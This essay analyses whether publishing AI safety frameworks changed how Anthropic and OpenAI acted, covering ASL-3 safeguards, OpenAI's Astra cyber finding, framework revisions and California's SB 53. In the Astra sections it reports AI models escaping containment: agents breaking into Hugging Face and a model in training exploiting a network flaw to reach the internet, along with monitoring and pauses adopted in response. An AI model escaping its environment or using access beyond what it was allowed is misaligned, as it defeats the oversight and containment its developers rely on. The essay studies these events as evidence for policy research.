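Publishing a plan affects a developer most directly through its budget. A company that has promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model is dangerous has to pay engineers to build them before that model exists. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started building its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it expected that one of its next models might.

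Employees and critics can also cite a published plan. An employee who thinks a release is premature can point to a sentence the company's leaders approved, which is easier than telling them their judgement is poor. The Midas Project based its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's framework, although Nolan reports that OpenAI disputes the charge.

Publishing a plan lets rival developers copy it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in footnotes that the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework, published only two months earlier, partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. This is good evidence that developers read one another's plans, but OpenAI borrowed a way of organising the work, which may not have made its models any safer.

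Finally, a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff, or be successfully sued. These risks grow as the promise gets more precise, so publishing can backfire by encouraging the company to write vaguer promises, move a threshold when a model gets close to it, or test less to avoid finding that a model has crossed a limit. Assessors have documented vaguer wording at xAI and Google DeepMind. There is little public evidence that any leading developer has cut back its testing for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did.

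### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In September 2023, Anthropic first committed to matching its safeguards to its models' abilities, and in October 2024 it outlined the ASL-3 protections. It applied them for the first time on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had ASL-2 protections. Anthropic says these include training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 calls for defences that would hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

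Anthropic's policy required the safeguards unless the company could rule out that Opus 4 needed them, and it could not. That rule is the best reason to think that the plan mattered. Without it, a manager who wanted to avoid the expense could have truthfully said that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. Anthropic could apply the safeguards at once because it had started building them early.

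Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under ASL-2, according to the system card for both models. If the company had mainly wanted to look careful, it could have announced the stricter safeguards for both. Instead, it applied them only to Opus 4, in line with its policy. But a company with no policy might also put more filters on its more capable model, so the comparison is stronger evidence against publicity as the motive than for the policy as the cause.

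Legal pressure is a weak alternative explanation, because Newsom did not sign SB 53 until four months later. Commercial motives explain part of the decision. Every developer wants to stop competitors from stealing its weights, so Anthropic would probably have improved its security eventually. It had less to gain commercially from stricter filters on weapons questions, which also block some legitimate work by paying customers.

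Anthropic's leaders may have added the safeguards because they were worried about biological weapons, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. That worry would probably have led them both to write such a policy and to add the safeguards, with or without a public document. But without a rule, even a worried company has to argue over each unclear case while under pressure to release. The policy probably led Anthropic to build the safeguards earlier and apply them on weaker evidence than it otherwise would have. It is unknown whether a private policy would have done the same.

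### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. The promise most relevant to Astra is in the version of 15 April 2025, in which OpenAI said that if a model reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. OpenAI also promised extra safeguards during the development of any model it forecast would reach Critical.

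On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said that only a group of testers would initially get the model's advanced cyber features. It released Astra two days later.

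Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August decision as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber concerns. It also presents the slowdown as a requirement of OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Some training and evaluation continued because it already met the new requirements. This may still have complied with the promise, which covers models that have reached Critical. In early August, OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached that threshold, only that it could not rule it out. The promise is also easy to satisfy, because OpenAI can end a halt by writing the missing standards, and no outsider has to approve them. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still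 described an update as something it would do in the future. So when its most serious threshold became relevant, OpenAI had publicly committed to act but had not published which safeguards would be enough.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the main rival explanation. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that OpenAI's research environments could not reliably contain its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives enough detail to tell what prompted some of the company's measures. The table combines that post with OpenAI's other statements and adds a stop the company made in September.

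| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Pause on frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The July incident in one post; the incident and the Astra finding together in another |
| Monitoring extended to all of Astra's tool use, beyond training and evaluation | The Astra finding |
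| Pause on Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | The Astra finding |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber features | The Critical rating |
| Eleven-day stop to training and evaluation of the most capable models | A second escape, on 20 September |

OpenAI therefore seems to have already been slowing its research when the threshold finding led it to add restrictions on one model. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. The added restrictions were still expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and after the Astra finding it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

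OpenAI also had reason to worry about government restrictions. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The week OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, the Trump administration was briefing companies on a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. A company in that position might well delay a model before the government ordered it to.

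SB 53 may also have contributed, because OpenAI had promised in its May compliance framework not to release a model whose safeguards were inadequate. A company has commercial reasons, too, to restrict who can use its best hacking tools, since an attack by one customer could bring lawsuits and drive away others.

These explanations fit the limits on Astra's cyber features better than they fit the internal pause. Anthropic had already released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. One of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". If one developer restricts cyber features without having a cyber threshold in its main policy, another probably would too.

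The framework probably led OpenAI to treat Astra more strictly than its other models and to announce the finding within a day. The July incident and government pressure probably account for more of the overall slowdown.

OpenAI's conduct in September supports that view. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI responded to the escape by stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, without needing a new threshold finding. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives that decision as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. An incident alone can evidently make OpenAI stop, so when a stop follows both an incident and a threshold finding, the framework is only part of the reason.

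### When companies rewrote their plans

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Gallagher reports that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

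The withdrawal is also some evidence that the promise had an effect, since a company has little reason to remove a commitment that it never expects to affect its decisions. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic supports this, but the pressure was to clear models, and no publicly known pause resulted. The promise may have influenced how people at Anthropic argued about test results without slowing development.

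Companies should sometimes revise their plans, because tests go out of date and early drafts contain mistakes. A revision looks like learning when the company cites new evidence about the danger or about its own methods, and the new rule would be about as hard to follow as the old one. It looks like retreat when the main reason is competition, or when a model was close to breaking the old rule.

By that standard, Anthropic's change was mostly a retreat. The company had learned that its tests could no longer clearly rule out the abilities it was worried about, but it could have changed how it judged a threshold and kept its promise to pause. It said it dropped the promise because of competition, and publishing a regular Risk Report is much less of a burden than pausing. The retreat may still have been right if pausing alone would only have given careless rivals the lead. Even so, the public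 promise did not hold once keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

OpenAI had adopted a narrower exception to its own commitments in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents this as a response to changes in the risks that all developers face. If a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

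That reasoning is sound, and the duty to announce an adjustment lets outsiders object. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak, because OpenAI could meet it with very modest safeguards if the rival had none. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk. In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI raised its safeguards and did not invoke the clause, so it has not yet obviously used the clause as an excuse to lower them.

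The same revision strengthened other parts of the framework. OpenAI added safeguards against models that cause harm on their own, as well as against people who misuse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the new version clearly better, particularly on the risks of misaligned models inside the company. But it also calls the new version "underspecified and totally inadequate", and says the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

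OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks that its framework covers, saying that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. The framework's earlier version had defined a Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and that ability seems serious enough to track.

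The table covers these changes and some others.

| Revision | Company's main reason | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: six months between tests instead of three | Short intervals led to rushed tests | Mostly learning |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards against misaligned models | Models were becoming more capable and autonomous | Learning |
| OpenAI, April 2025: no more tracking of persuasion | Needs solutions across society | Partly retreat |
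| OpenAI, April 2025: adjustment if a rival releases a risky model | A rival can raise everyone's risk | Possible future retreat |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no general promise to pause | Competitors would not pause | Mostly retreat |
| Anthropic, May 2026: new wording for the CB-2 weapons threshold | Tracks the danger better | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September 2026: written safety case before frontier training continues | Lessons from recent training and incidents | Learning, if OpenAI adopts it |

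The last of these comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

Companies have mostly strengthened the parts of their plans that require engineering work and documents, and weakened the parts that could make them fall behind competitors. OpenAI's recent proposals fit this pattern. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and now wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. OpenAI was evidently willing to pause alone for eleven days, but nobody knows whether it would do so for six months.

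### Before and after SB 53

If legal force made published plans more effective, developers should have behaved differently after January 2026. The clearest change is in reporting. Complaints about late and missing system cards have mostly given way to disputes about their content, as one would expect from a law that requires a report by the day of release. But this comparison is based on a handful of cases, and a year of public criticism over late reports may also have contributed to the change.

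The law also led developers to publish new documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It is less clear whether publishing them changed any testing. When OpenAI published its compliance framework, it said that its older framework included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". If that is right, the law required less than OpenAI was already doing, at least in those areas.

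The institute's grades allow a rough comparison across companies, because its last two editions fall on either side of the law's start. SB 53 probably covers all five American developers in both editions, and probably has little practical hold on the three Chinese ones. Converting the published letter grades to numbers gives these average changes:

| Group | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
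| Five American developers | −0.28 | +0.04 |
| Three Chinese developers | −1.10 | +0.23 |
| American change minus Chinese change | +0.82 | −0.19 |

The American companies' grades for risk assessment held up much better than the Chinese companies' grades, but the American companies did slightly worse on safety frameworks, the documents that SB 53 most directly regulates. The risk assessment result could suggest that the law protected the quality of the American companies' testing, but for that to be true, the law would have to have improved the testing without improving the plans.

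The main problem with the result for risk assessment is that it doesn't show why the Chinese companies' grades fell further. The change of reviewers between editions may have contributed. The two groups also differ in their home governments, their models and how much they publish in English. Chance is a smaller concern, because there are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight and no other choice gives as large a gap.

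### What a sound study would compare

An ideal study would randomly assign some developers to publish a plan and others to keep one private, then compare their conduct rather than their documents. It would measure how much effort testers spent on elicitation, how long the company took to add safeguards after a worrying result, how often it delayed a release, and how often its models escaped their controls. No government is likely to run such an experiment, and with fewer than a dozen leading developers, one unusual company could determine the result.

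Differences in when laws take effect can sometimes substitute for random assignment, but they help little here because New York and Illinois will regulate largely the same companies that California already does. The records that SB 53 creates also lack a baseline, because California has no confidential summaries of internal use from before 2026.

The events of 2026 also came too close together to separate their effects. Within nine months, SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its policy, the Commerce Department intervened against a released model, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and six companies signed the White House accord. When OpenAI announced in November that it would admit outside assessors, California was suing it, and the company's chief executive had already promised to embed evaluators. ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure, but the timing can't show which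 pressure mattered most.

A more practical study would compare risks within each company. Developers have published thresholds for some risks and not others, so five companies and five kinds of risk would give 25 cases instead of five. Researchers could check whether testing and safeguards grew faster where a company had published a threshold. A lawsuit or a change of leadership would distort this comparison less because it would affect all of a company's risks. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would still distort it by drawing attention to cyberattacks.

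OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 offers a small test of whether published thresholds attract resources. If they do, OpenAI should have tested persuasion less after the removal, relative to cyberattacks, than it did before. Even a clear fall could have another explanation, because a company may lose interest in testing for a risk before dropping it from its plan.
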